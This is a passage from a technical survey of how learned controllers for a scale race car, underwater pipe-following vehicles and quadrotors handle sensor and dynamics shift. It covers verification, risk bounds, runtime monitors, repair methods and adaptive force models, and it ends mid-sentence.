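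In the simulator, a group of long readings to one side usually meant that the corridor turned there, and steering into the opening avoided a crash. The network therefore steers towards the gap. At the full steering angle of 15°, the car's heading changes by 82° per second and it follows a circle of radius 1.68 m. After about half a second it is within 0.3 m of the wall, which breaks the constraint. If we treat the car as a point, it hits the wall after about 0.7 seconds.

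A single bad scan wouldn't be enough to cause a crash. In a tenth of a second at full steering, the car turns by 8° and moves less than 2 cm sideways, and a correct scan immediately afterwards would let the controller recover. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the additional crashes to consistently bad LiDAR data, which fits this estimate. They also reproduced the effect in simulation by removing five randomly chosen rays around the turn. With those rays missing, four controllers completed 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of their simulated runs safely. In the unmodified corridor, the same four had avoided the walls in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of 10 runs, respectively.

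The proof was correct, but it assumed that the car receives exact distances, which it did not in the unmodified corridor. The bicycle model was also only approximate, but covering the surfaces prevented most of the crashes without changing the car's dynamics, so the sensor model is the more likely cause.

This is covariate shift if the false gap produces a scan unlike that of any real opening. The correct command for such a scan is to drive straight on, which the network never had to learn. But 21 distances describe a corridor coarsely, so a false gap could produce exactly the same scan as a real opening. That would be concept shift, because the correct command for the same scan would differ between the two places, and no controller that relies on one scan alone could be right in both.

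This ambiguity may be one reason the team failed to train a robust controller. They could simulate the missing rays fairly accurately, but neither training algorithm produced a network that handled them, and the paper doesn't establish why. The networks had no memory, so they couldn't compare a suspicious distance reading with the one from a tenth of a second earlier. Using Verisig also ruled out convolutional networks, which Ivanov and colleagues consider much more effective for such inputs.

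### Putting the reflections into the model

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the ideal sensor model with one fitted to 115 of the physical runs. They kept the geometric model and added a neural network classifier that uses the car's estimated position and the ideal scan to flag the rays likely to reflect. The model then sets each flagged ray to 5 m. A network that output distances directly would be continuous, so in going from 1 m to 5 m it would also produce every distance in between. Verisig would have to check all of those distances, even though real reflections don't produce them.

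The classifier they chose labelled all 21 rays correctly in 87% of scans, measured on the training data because there were too few runs to set some aside for testing. The team also checked simulated runs against physical ones. For the controller they later verified, 92% of simulated runs and 90% of corridor runs were safe. For another controller, 88% of simulated runs were safe but only 40% of corridor runs were, so the model leaves out much of what made that controller crash.

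Waite and colleagues then trained a second network, a denoiser, to convert a corrupted scan back into the ideal one before it reaches the controller. They left the controller's weights unchanged. With both the reflections and the denoiser in the model, Verisig proved that the car takes the turn without crashing from anywhere in the 20 cm starting strip. The proof covered 8,236 starting intervals at about three hours each. Run one after another, these would take almost three years of computing, compared with about 90 hours for the 2019 proof for this controller.

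This proof has a more realistic premise than the earlier one, but it is still a premise. It assumes that reflections occur where the classifier predicts them, and Waite and colleagues left trials on the physical car to future work. (They also state that the 2019 study verified all twelve controllers, whereas its own results list seven. The controller they used is one of the seven.)

### Estimating how bad the worst runs are

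Verification gives a yes or no answer, and only for controllers small enough to analyse. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) instead measured how badly this car fails in its worst runs. They trained six new controllers and simulated 50,000 runs of each with three sensor models. One model gave nearly exact distances, one dropped five random rays for the whole run, and one used a generative network trained on real scans. The generative model led to steering commands closest to those from real scans, so its results deserve the most weight.

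For each run, let $d(x(t))$ be the car's distance to the nearest wall and $d_w$ the smallest distance allowed. The quantity of interest is how far the car broke the limit at its worst moment:

$$Z=-\min_t\big(d(x(t))-d_w\big).$$

A negative $Z$ means the car kept its distance throughout the run. The value-at-risk at 90% is the level that $Z$ stays at or below in 90% of runs. Because 50,000 runs are only a sample, Cleaveland and colleagues used a slightly higher percentile, about the 91.6th, to get an upper bound on the true value-at-risk with 95% confidence.

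With nearly exact distances, this bound was negative for all six controllers, 4 to 9 cm inside the limit, but with the generative model it was positive for all of them, 5 to 12 cm beyond the limit. The controllers' ranking also changed. The controller with the lowest risk under the ideal sensor had the highest risk under the generative model, and the one ranked fifth became the safest.

The paper also derives a bound for a sensor that differs from the modelled one. If every run with the new sensor stays within a distance $\Delta$ of the matching run with the old one, the car's closest approach to a wall changes by at most $\Delta$, so the risk rises by at most $\Delta$. A less pessimistic version replaces $\Delta$ with the risk of the gap between matching runs. Cleaveland and colleagues tested this version by predicting risk under the generative model from runs with dropped rays, measuring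 risk as the average $Z$ over the worst tenth of runs. The predicted bounds were 1.6 to 2.5 m, and the measured risks were 10 to 18 cm. A bound wider than the corridor can't be used to tell whether the car will hit a wall, although the two safest controllers did have the two lowest bounds. Estimating the gap also requires runs with the new sensor, and they acknowledge that the risk could be measured directly from those runs.

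*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) combines a statistical bound with a reachability proof. In their one-tenth-scale car, a neural network estimates the car's state from LiDAR and a conventional feedback controller steers. They divide the possible states into regions and use conformal prediction to bound the largest estimation error in each region during a run. To keep the probability that any bound fails during the run to at most 5%, they might allow 4% for states near the turn, where errors are large, and 1% for the straight. The verification tool Verisig then adds each region's error bound to the measurements there and computes the states the car can reach.

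Bounds that vary with the car's state gave much smaller reachable sets than bounds that vary only with time, so Geng and colleagues can prove more with the same data. Like the bound on stopping distances, this guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. If someone fits a steel door in the corridor, for example, the engineers have to collect new calibration runs.

### Repairing the input at runtime

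A denoiser like the one for the F1/10 has to be trained for a specific environment. *DC4L* (Lin, Jang and colleagues, 2023) describes a more general system, SuperStAR, which corrects images while an image classifier is in use, without changing the classifier. It measures how far the distribution of a batch of recent images is from that of clean images. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then reduces this distance by applying a sequence of corrections from a library, such as noise removal and contrast adjustment. A separate check tries to predict when corrections would do more harm than good.

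Lin and Lee (2025) repair the data in *Monitor and Recover* because the usual alternative, detecting unfamiliar inputs and then abstaining from a decision, is a poor option when no person is there to take over. At top speed, the F1/10 travels 24 cm between steering commands, so its controller can't abstain for long.

On ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, SuperStAR raised a standard classifier's accuracy under one kind of sensor noise from 28.6% to 42.8%. The classifier scored 74.5% on clean images, so SuperStAR recovered about a third of the accuracy lost to the noise. It slightly lowered accuracy under snow and frost for all six classifiers tested, for example from 30.5% to 29.3% under snow. On a second dataset, one classifier lost 3.6 percentage points under a type of noise that SuperStAR wrongly flagged as correctable.

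These results are for single images, and Lin and colleagues did not test SuperStAR on the F1/10 or any other vehicle. They list its speed of response as a limitation. The method relies on a corruption persisting, as snowfall does, and one of their examples used a batch of 1,000 images. The F1/10 takes ten scans a second, so it would need 100 seconds to collect that many, but its reflections come and go as it passes each surface.

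### Ensembles that see only part of the input

Another approach is to make sure that some part of the controller never receives the faulty reading. Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, train several networks with memory, each on a different random subset of the sensor channels. Every network outputs a command $\mu_n$ and a variance $\sigma_n^2$ that expresses how uncertain the command is. The controller combines them one at a time. If the combined command so far is $\bar\mu$ with variance $\bar\sigma^2$, the next network changes it to

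$$\bar\mu+k\,(\mu_n-\bar\mu),\qquad k=\frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2+\sigma_n^2}.$$

Suppose such an ensemble steered the F1/10. The networks combined so far output 0° with a variance of 1, and the next one receives a reflected ray and outputs 10° with a variance of 9. Then $k=0.1$ and the combined command is 1°. If that network gave the same wrong output with a variance of 1, the command would be 5°. The method therefore depends on faulty inputs increasing a network's variance.

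After every step, the system treats the combined command as correct and adjusts each network's weights to bring its output closer to that command. No expert has to supply the right answer, but the method still retrains all the networks during operation. If the combined command is wrong, the networks learn the mistake.

In tests on simulated walking robots, Lemmel and colleagues added a constant offset of 0.1 to one joint-angle reading of a four-legged robot, and the robot could no longer walk. Ensembles in which each network had a 50% or 70% chance of receiving each channel recovered close to their original performance over 100 episodes of adjustment, with three random seeds each. An ensemble whose networks received every channel did not recover, and neither did any ensemble with the adjustment switched off. When a different joint reading was stuck at zero, recovery was only partial. In a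 third test, with gradually increasing noise on two channels of another robot, the adjustment let the robot travel farther before it collapsed. The paper reports all of these results as curves and gives no summary figure for how much performance returned.

No one has tested these ensembles on the F1/10 either, and the car would be a harder case. A simulated robot that stumbles can start another episode, while the car reaches the wall in about 0.7 seconds. The car also tends to lose several rays at once, and Lemmel and colleagues say that simultaneous faults in several sensors remain untested. If each network receives each ray with a probability of 50%, one faulty ray would affect half the networks on average, but five would leave only one network in 32 unaffected. An ensemble of ten would then have only a 27% chance of including an unaffected network.

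## Underwater vehicles whose water and sensor data differ from training

Water conditions can change both what an underwater vehicle's sensors measure and how the vehicle moves. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues give an example of each in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. Extra dust particles in the water degrade sonar images, and a strong current makes the vehicle respond differently to its commands. Either could cause a collision, even if engineers proved the vehicle safe before deployment.

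The vehicle comes from Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. It follows a pipeline along the ocean floor and must avoid obstacles without losing track of the pipe. A forward-looking sonar detects obstacles, and a side-looking sonar tracks the pipe. Learned components convert the sonar images into distances and headings, which a neural-network controller uses to steer.

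Murky water causes covariate shift if the sonar images differ from the training images but still determine the distance to the pipe. If the murk hides the pipe completely, many distances produce the same image, so no controller can recover the distance from that image alone. A current changes the vehicle's dynamics.

In two of the studies below, the vehicle counts as safe while it stays between 10 and 50 m from the pipe. This is the range of the side-looking sonar, so a vehicle that violates the limits may lose track of the pipe but has not necessarily hit anything. Both studies model motion in a horizontal plane and set no limit on height above the seabed.

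Suppose the vehicle travels parallel to the pipe at 0.49 m/s, 12 m away, and a current of 0.1 m/s pushes it towards the pipe. Unless the controller compensates, the vehicle crosses the 10 m limit after 20 seconds. To hold its distance, it has to point about 12° away from the pipe, which would carry it away from the pipe in still water.

### From a strange image to an alarm

A team at Vanderbilt University developed a runtime monitor that compares each sensor input with the training data. *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, lists the pipe-following vehicle among the monitor's test systems and includes loss of the pipe from view as an example. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) explains the method in detail, using camera images from a simulated car. The same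 steps apply to sonar images.

The monitor first scores how unusual an input is. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code and reconstructs it from that code. The autoencoder is trained on the same data as the component the monitor protects, so it usually reconstructs familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. For each input $z$, the monitor draws several slightly different codes, which give reconstructions $z'_1,\dots,z'_N$. It scores each reconstruction by its squared error, $\|z-z'_k\|^2$.

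Calibration then converts each score into a p-value, the fraction of held-out calibration images that score at least as high as the new one. The car tests used 2,040 calibration images, so if 20 of them score at least as high as the new image, the p-value is about 0.01.

If new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration images, about 1% of them will have p-values this low by chance. The car's camera delivers 20 images a second, so an alarm triggered by every such value would go off about once every five seconds on a normal drive. The monitor therefore combines the p-values into a number $M$, which becomes large only when many of them are small:

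$$M=\int_0^1\prod_{k=1}^{N}\varepsilon\,p_k^{\,\varepsilon-1}\,d\varepsilon .$$

Ten p-values of 0.5 give $\ln M\approx-1.6$, and ten of 0.01 give $\ln M\approx 19$. From one image to the next, the monitor keeps a running total,

$$S_t=\max\big(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln M_{t-1}-\delta\big),$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. One setting in the car tests was $\delta=6$ and $\tau=156$. With these values, a strange image whose ten p-values are all 0.01 adds 13 to the total, and it takes 12 such images to trigger the alarm. An ordinary image subtracts 7.6, so after a single strange image the total is back at zero two images later.

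In the test, a learned component estimated the distance to a stopped car ahead, and a second network controlled the braking. The training images had simulated rain at levels between 0 and 20 out of 100. Rain changed the images but not the tyres' grip, so the covariate shift involved no change in dynamics. In one run with heavier rain, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 m and the vehicle hit the stopped car.

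Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 200 runs, 92 of which had rain beyond the training range. The monitor raised an alarm in all 92, after an average of 18 to 20 images, or just under a second. It raised at most two false alarms in the other 108 runs. A faster variant, which measures how far an input lies from the centre of the training data in a network's internal representation, took 12 to 21 images and also gave at most two false alarms. The researchers chose thresholds to keep delays short and report no separate test runs, so the monitor may do somewhat worse on new data. Computing time is another limit. The autoencoder version took 75 ms per image with 20 reconstructions, too slow for images arriving every 50 ms, but 37 ms with ten.

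These figures are for the car. Karsai and colleagues report short delays and few false alarms only in general terms, so the monitor's performance under water is unclear. A delay of the same number of images could last much longer there. In one model of the pipe-following vehicle, the controller receives a reading once a second. If the monitor needed 19 readings, the current in the earlier example would carry the vehicle 1.9 m towards the pipe before the alarm, leaving 10 cm of its 2 m margin.

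### Unusual inputs and dangerous ones

Cai and Koutsoukos also tested the monitor on a car that steers directly from camera images, with black lines painted on the road to mislead it. The monitor detected the lines in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69, so treating each detection as a prediction of a crash would have been wrong about a third of the time. Cai and Koutsoukos leave open how to tell from the images alone which runs will end in a crash.

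Koutsoukos notes in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that autoencoders have difficulty reproducing fine detail, which raises the score even if the controller's output doesn't depend on that detail. He therefore weights the reconstruction error by a saliency map, which estimates how much each part of the image contributes to the output. An odd texture on the seabed would then count for less than an odd shape where the pipe should be.

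The monitor can also make the opposite error and miss an unfamiliar input that looks ordinary. Koutsoukos tested a version of it on airport photographs, with aeroplanes and ground vehicles as the known classes and people as the unknown one. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.85, so a randomly chosen image of a person scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen image of a known class about 85% of the time.

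Even a perfect detector of unusual images would miss the danger in the cross-current example. A pipe 12 m away and parallel to the vehicle produces an ordinary sonar image, and the images remain ordinary as the vehicle drifts closer. The vehicle's response to its commands has changed, but no single image shows this.

Karsai and colleagues also describe a runtime check that computes the states the vehicle could reach under the latest command and switches to a fallback controller if any of them is unsafe. The check doesn't depend on whether the input is unusual. In a demonstration on an F1/10 car, a learned camera-based controller had collisions without the check and none with it. But the computed states will be wrong if the equations of motion leave out a water current.

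### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

Ruchkin and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania, propose to monitor whether the assumptions behind a safety proof still hold. They used Verisig, the tool from the F1/10 study, to verify a model of the pipe-following vehicle, and they list six assumptions:

- A1: the vehicle is in a state from which verification succeeded.
- A2: it responds to commands as the model predicts, within some error.
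- A3: the error in the distance to an obstacle is bounded.
- A4: the errors in the distance and heading to the pipe are bounded.
- A5: the obstacle detector misses no obstacles.
- A6: it reports no obstacles that aren't there.

Some of these matter only some of the time. When the detector reports an obstacle, a missed obstacle is not the problem, so A5 is irrelevant. When it reports none, A3 and A6 are irrelevant. With $D$ for "the detector reports an obstacle", the proof applies if

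$$(\neg D\wedge A_1\wedge A_2\wedge A_4\wedge A_5)\;\vee\;(D\wedge A_1\wedge A_2\wedge A_3\wedge A_4\wedge A_6).$$

(The formula printed in the paper has A5 and A6 the other way round, which contradicts its own explanation.)

The vehicle is safe if this condition holds, and may still be safe if it fails. For example, if the proof allows an error of 1 m in the distance to the pipe and the real error is 3 m, A4 fails, but a vehicle 30 m from the pipe still has plenty of room on both sides. The probability that the condition holds is therefore a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle is safe, so a monitor that estimates the first probability correctly will err towards needless alarms.

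In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) built a smaller version without obstacles and tested it in a detailed simulator. The vehicle heads towards the pipe from 12 to 22 m away and must turn sharply to stay at least 10 m from it. In each run, a fin has a 33% chance of sticking, which changes the vehicle's dynamics by limiting how fast it can turn.

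One monitor checks A1 with a particle filter, which maintains many guesses of the vehicle's position and heading and weights each by how well it fits the readings. The monitor outputs the weighted share of guesses that lie in the verified region. A second monitor checks A2 by testing whether the last four readings are consistent with the model. In the cross-current example, with readings two seconds apart, the distance to the pipe falls by 60 cm over four readings, while a still-water model predicts no change. If the permitted error is less than 60 cm, the second monitor can detect a danger that the image monitor would miss.

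The researchers calibrate each monitor so that, for example, an assumption holds in as close as possible to 80% of the cases where the monitor's confidence is 80%. They then combine the two monitors' confidences. The simplest way is to multiply them, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. This would be exact if the monitors were perfectly calibrated and the assumptions failed independently.

In 194 simulated runs, the vehicle had only a 6% chance of staying safe once an assumption failed. A failed assumption was therefore a good predictor of danger in this scenario, partly because the vehicle had to make a sharp turn close to the limit. In open water, 30 m from the pipe, a stuck fin would matter much less.

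Ruchkin and colleagues again measure how well the monitors predict safety by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The position monitor scored 0.80 and the model monitor 0.66. Multiplying their outputs gave 0.82, barely better than the position monitor alone. A Bayesian combination reached 0.92, but it has to learn from recordings in which both monitors run and the engineers know whether the assumptions held. Engineers can easily make such recordings for a stuck fin in a simulator, but they cannot make them for a fault that nobody has thought of.

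Engineers can also tune the monitors to be more cautious. Before this tuning, the product overestimated the chance of safety by up to 18 percentage points, depending on the confidence level. Afterward, it underestimated the chance at every level, and its average error rose from 11 to 31 points. The tuned monitors would therefore miss fewer dangers but interrupt more missions.

ReSonAte, a related framework, estimates risk from the conditional probabilities that link a system's state to failures. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes how Hartsell and colleagues used ReSonAte in 2021 to build an assurance case for the BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle that tracks pipelines and avoids rocks and plants. The assurance case is a structured argument that the vehicle's risks are as low as reasonably practicable. ReSonAte provides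 a risk estimate for an unusual condition instead of just an alarm, but the estimate depends on how well the probabilities describe the water where the vehicle operates.

### A repair that protects verified starting positions

A monitor can stop a faulty controller but doesn't fix it. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) changes the controller's network in a version of the same pipe-following problem. Ordinary repair methods can fix the vehicle's behaviour from one starting position but break it from another. The paper's algorithm, Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR), rejects any change that causes a failure from the protected starting positions it samples.

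With $y_t$ for the distance to the pipe at time $t$, and $G$ for "always", the specification is

$$\varphi=G_{t\in[0,30]}\big(y_t>10\;\wedge\;y_t<50\big).$$

The vehicle moves at 0.4855 m/s and starts 12 to 22 m from the pipe, at a heading between 10° and 30°. In 30 seconds it covers 14.6 m, so it can't reach the 50 m limit from any of these positions, and only the 10 m limit matters. If it starts 12 m away, heading 30° towards the pipe, and doesn't turn, it crosses the 10 m limit after about eight seconds.

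Lu and colleagues divided the starting positions and headings into 2,000 regions, each 0.1 m by 1°. They ran Verisig on each region and simulated 100 random starts within it. Verisig proved 141 regions safe. Another 963 had no failures in simulation but were not proved safe, and the remaining 896 had at least one simulated failure.

The search scores a run by its smallest distance to either limit, written $\rho$. A run that comes within 10.5 m of the pipe scores 0.5, and one that reaches 9.8 m scores −0.2. ISAR first picks the failing region with the highest average score, because it is probably the easiest to repair. It then adds a little random noise to all the network's weights $\theta$ and computes

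$$\hat e(\theta)=\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{starts to repair}}\rho\;+\;\lambda\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{protected starts}}\log\rho .$$

The logarithm penalises changes that bring a protected run close to a limit. A protected run with 1 m to spare contributes 0, and one with 1 cm to spare contributes −4.6. As in ordinary simulated annealing, the search can accept a change that lowers the total, which helps it escape from a poor solution. But it rejects any change that makes $\rho$ negative for any protected sample. Once a region has no failing samples, ISAR adds it to the protected set and moves on to the next.

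Verisig is too slow to run during the search, so it runs again only at the end. The table shows the number of regions in each group.

| Controller | Proven safe | No failure found, not proven | Failure found | Earlier proofs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 141 | 963 | 896 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 141 | 963 | 896 | 0 |
| Annealing without protection | 132 | 1,702 | 166 | 9 |
| ISAR | 173 | 1,661 | 166 | 0 |

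Gradient ascent found no acceptable change. ISAR removed the failures from 730 of the 896 failing regions, or about 81%, and kept all 141 proofs. The worst sampled run in each region averaged 1.5 m from breaking a limit before the repair and 4.5 m afterwards. Annealing without protection repaired as many regions but lost nine proofs, though those nine regions may still be safe.

"Repaired" is a weaker claim than "proven safe". The number of proven regions rose by only 32, and 83% of all regions still had neither a proof nor a known failure. ISAR also checks each region with the same 100 starts it used to adjust the weights. Even 100 successes on fresh starts would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and successes on reused starts are weaker evidence. The protection is also based only on samples until Verisig confirms it. If a proof had failed at the end, the engineers would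 have had to repeat the search with more samples or a stronger penalty.

By a strict definition, ISAR is retraining, because it changes every weight in the network and runs offline after someone has found the failures. However, it starts from the deployed controller, needs no new recordings and is designed to keep the behaviour that already works. The seven rounds of search took roughly half an hour. Verification takes far longer, at about 130 hours of processor time for each pass over the 2,000 regions. Other repair methods, discussed with the F-16, leave the weights unchanged and correct the controller's output.

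Lu and colleagues kept the vehicle's dynamics the same and assumed negligible sensor noise, so their experiment also involved no shift. They repaired failures that the controller already had in still water. A 0.1 m/s current towards the pipe would move the vehicle 3 m closer in 30 seconds if the controller didn't compensate, enough to use up the margin in some of the repaired regions. Engineers could run ISAR again with the current in the model, but they would first have to verify every region again, because a still-water proof doesn't show which starting positions are safe in a current.

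### Evidence from real water

There is little field evidence on learned controllers in changing currents. Ruchkin and colleagues tested their monitors in a simulator, and Lu and colleagues repaired their controller on a model. *UNav-Sim* (2023) is also a simulator, in which a learned policy follows a pipe using images from a downward-looking camera. The policy chooses a point one metre away, and a model predictive controller, which plans its commands with equations of motion, steers the vehicle there. In this setup, a current would first affect the conventional controller, and the learned policy would receive unfamiliar images if that controller failed to correct the vehicle's drift.

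*DREAM* (2025) includes a tank trial of a system that guides a BlueROV2 on underwater surveys. Its developers laid out oyster shells and a pipe that stood in for a shipwreck. The system ran in real time, and the vehicle had to cope with slow cross-currents, drag from its tether, uneven turning and surface reflections. The system included a PD stage, a conventional form of feedback control, so the low-level control may not have been learned. The vehicle also carried a velocity sensor, which can reveal drift directly, whereas the controller that Lu and colleagues repaired receives only a heading and a distance.

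In a simulated shipwreck survey, the same system covered the whole wreck without a collision, while a simpler version covered 60% of it and sometimes drifted outside the permitted area. The tank trial tested feasibility in slow currents and did not measure how strong a current has to be before the vehicle breaks a distance limit.

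## Drones near the ground and in strong wind

A quadrotor is a drone with four rotors. Close to the ground, the air under the rotors gives it extra lift that it doesn't have higher up, which is known as ground effect. In wind, moving air pushes it off its path. In both situations the controller's equations leave out a force, so engineers add it as an unknown term:

$$m\dot v=\underbrace{mg+f_{\text{rotors}}}_{\text{known}}+\underbrace{d(x)}_{\text{unknown}}.$$

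Here $m$ is the drone's mass, $v$ its velocity and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The state $x$ includes height, velocity, tilt and rotor commands. If a model fitted to recorded flights predicts $d(x)$ well, the controller can subtract the prediction from the force it commands.

Ground effect at a height of 10 cm above the same floor is the same on every landing. A drone that descends lower or faster than before therefore changes $P(x)$ but not $d$, which is covariate shift in the strict sense. Wind changes the force on the drone even at the same height, speed and tilt, so the dynamics have changed, unless the engineers count the wind as an unmeasured input, like the wetness of the road in the braking example.

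### A learned model of ground effect

In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) fitted a neural network to the unknown force on a 1.47 kg quadrotor. A pilot flew it by hand for about six minutes, mostly at heights between 5 cm and 1.5 m. The team calculated the unknown force at each moment by multiplying the measured acceleration by the mass, then subtracting gravity and the thrust expected from a bench test.

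In ten take-offs and landings, a conventional controller had a final height error of 13 cm because ground effect held the drone up. When the controller compensated for the force predicted by a learned model, the error fell to zero. If the controller had a position gain of 8 N/m, meaning it pushes back with 8 N for every metre of error, 13 cm would correspond to about 1 N of unmodelled lift, or 7% of the drone's weight.

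The team used spectral normalisation, which rescales the weights of each layer, to keep the network's output from changing with its input faster than a chosen limit. With a limit of 2 N per metre, for example, descending by 10 cm can change the predicted force by at most 0.2 N if the other inputs stay the same. Without the limit, the network sometimes produced unexpected commands that made the real drone crash. The paper doesn't report how many crashes occurred or establish whether unfamiliar states caused them.

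The recordings covered vertical speeds of up to 1 m/s in either direction. For descents at 1 to 2 m/s, the limited network's predictions continued smoothly from the recorded range, while the unrestricted network's were much less smooth. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the limited network generalises, but smooth predictions can still be wrong.

In a second experiment, the drone circled partly over a table and partly over open floor. The learned force reduced the drone's height error from 15.3 cm to 2.7 cm, but the team first had to record new flights and give the network the drone's horizontal position. At the same height above the floor, ground effect is much stronger over the table. If the network didn't receive the horizontal position, the drone's dynamics would appear to change when it crossed the table's edge.

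### Distrusting the model where it has little data

A drone has to land fast to learn how air behaves in a fast landing, and it may crash before it has learned enough. *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a covariate shift problem. Its method starts with slow descents and attempts a faster one only when a bound on the model's error indicates that the landing will be safe. A landing counts as safe if the drone touches down at less than 1 m/s.

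Let $P_{\text{src}}(x)$ be the distribution of states in the flights so far and $P_{\text{trg}}(x)$ the distribution along a planned path. The method predicts a probability distribution $P(y\mid x)$ for the force $y$ and chooses it by solving a minimax problem:

$$\min_{P}\;\max_{Q\in\Gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{trg}},\,y\sim Q(\cdot\mid x)}\left[-\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

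$P_0$ is a base guess made before any flight, for example a force of zero with a variance of 1. $Q$ is the force's true behaviour as chosen by an imaginary opponent, who makes the prediction as bad as possible on the planned path. The opponent must choose from the set $\Gamma$, which contains only behaviours that match certain averages in the recordings, within a tolerance. The recordings therefore restrict the opponent in states the drone has often visited and hardly at all elsewhere.

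The solution has the form

$$P(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)\,\theta^{\top}\Phi(x,y)\big),\qquad r(x)=\frac{P_{\text{src}}(x)}{P_{\text{trg}}(x)}.$$

The features $\Phi$ can come from the last layer of a neural network, and the weights $\theta$ are fitted to the recordings. The factor $r(x)$ is the density ratio from the wet-road example. Where it is close to zero, the exponential is close to 1 and the prediction returns to the base guess. The ratio thus reduces the influence of the recordings on the parts of the path that are far from them. (Some conformal methods use density ratios to reweight calibration errors instead.)

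If the base guess is Gaussian with variance $\sigma_0^2$ and the features are quadratic in $y$, the prediction is also Gaussian, with variance

$$\sigma^2(x)=\frac{1}{2\,r(x)\,\theta_y+1/\sigma_0^2}.$$

Here $\theta_y$ is the weight on the $y^2$ term. Suppose $\theta_y=12$, the base guess is 0 N with a variance of 1, and the recordings alone suggest an upward force of 1 N. At $r=1$, the model predicts 0.96 N with a standard deviation of 0.2 N. At $r=0$, it predicts 0 N with a standard deviation of 1 N. The model's estimate of the force at $r=0$ is no better than it was before the first flight, but its standard deviation now reflects that.

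### Deciding whether a landing may be flown

Liu and colleagues use the uncertainty about the force to bound how far the drone can stray from its plan. If the force model is never wrong by more than $\epsilon_m$ along the path, the tracking error shrinks exponentially to at most $\gamma\epsilon_m$, where $\gamma$ depends on the feedback gains. For purely vertical motion, their proof limits the error in speed to $2\epsilon_m/K$, where $K$ is one of these gains. A path is acceptable if every drone trajectory within the bound is safe.

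Suppose $K$ is 4 N per m/s and each planned path ends with a touchdown at 0.6 m/s. For the table, also suppose that the largest force error is one standard deviation and that the density ratio is constant along each path.

| Density ratio | Predicted force | Standard deviation | Worst touchdown speed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 N | 0.20 N | 0.70 m/s | accept |
| 0.1 | 0.71 N | 0.54 N | 0.87 m/s | accept |
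| 0 | 0 N | 1.00 N | 1.10 m/s | reject |

The last path may be safe, but there isn't enough recorded data to confirm it. The algorithm flies the fastest path it has accepted, adds the new data, refits the force model and checks all the paths again. After a few flights nearby, the density ratio on the rejected path rises, and the path may pass. The force model changes after each flight, but the feedback gains stay the same. Checking the worst case also makes the planner less likely to choose a path that looks fast and safe only because of an error in the model, a problem that also affects world models.

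The paper proves two bounds on the force error. The first is proportional to $W$, the largest value of $P_{\text{trg}}/P_{\text{src}}$, so it is small for a path that stays close to earlier flights and infinite for one that enters a completely new region. The second depends on the distance to the nearest recorded state. If neither the true force nor the predicted force changes by more than 2 N per metre, flying 10 cm from that state adds at most 0.4 N to the error. Spectral normalisation can enforce this limit on the network's predictions, but the limit on the true force is an assumption about the aerodynamics.

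Liu and colleagues found the full bound too hard to evaluate, so they replaced $\epsilon_m$ with the largest predicted standard deviation along the path, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. For landing, they set $\beta=1$. A Gaussian error stays within one standard deviation only about 68% of the time at any single point, so the actual error could be well above their "worst case".

The landing tests ran only in simulation. The algorithm began with slow descents and moved on to faster ones while staying within the speed limit. It eventually landed faster than versions of the same algorithm that used Gaussian processes (the usual statistical tool for such problems) with two common settings. The simulator computed ground effect with the network that Shi and colleagues had trained on real flights. Those flights included no descents faster than 1 m/s, so the simulator's "true" force in any faster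 descent was the network's extrapolation. Vertical landing also has only two state variables, height and speed, which makes density ratios fairly easy to estimate. Adding wind, tilt and sideways motion would require far more data.

### Neural-Fly adjusts a few numbers in flight

Collecting recordings in every possible wind is impractical, and a gust may be over before anyone could refit a network. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, therefore divide the unknown force into a part that depends on the drone's state and a part that depends on the wind $w$:

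$$d(x,w)\approx\phi(x)\,a(w).$$

The features $\phi$ are the outputs of a neural network that stays fixed after training. The coefficients $a$ change in flight, and a small onboard computer can update them 50 times a second because there are only 12, four for each direction in space, compared with about 6,900 weights in the network.

Suppose that in a steady wind the coefficient is 2 N and the drone turns so that its feature value rises from 0.5 to 1. The force rises from 1 N to 2 N, and Neural-Fly predicts this immediately because the feature already describes the effect of turning. A method that estimates the total force directly can detect the extra 1 N only after it has moved the drone. If the wind changes, Neural-Fly also has to wait for the drone's motion to change, but it only has to correct the coefficient.

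The correction combines two errors. The first is the difference between the predicted force $\phi\hat a$ and a noisy measurement $y$ of the real one, and the second is the tracking error $s$, which combines errors in position and velocity. With $\hat a$ for the current estimate of the coefficients, the update is

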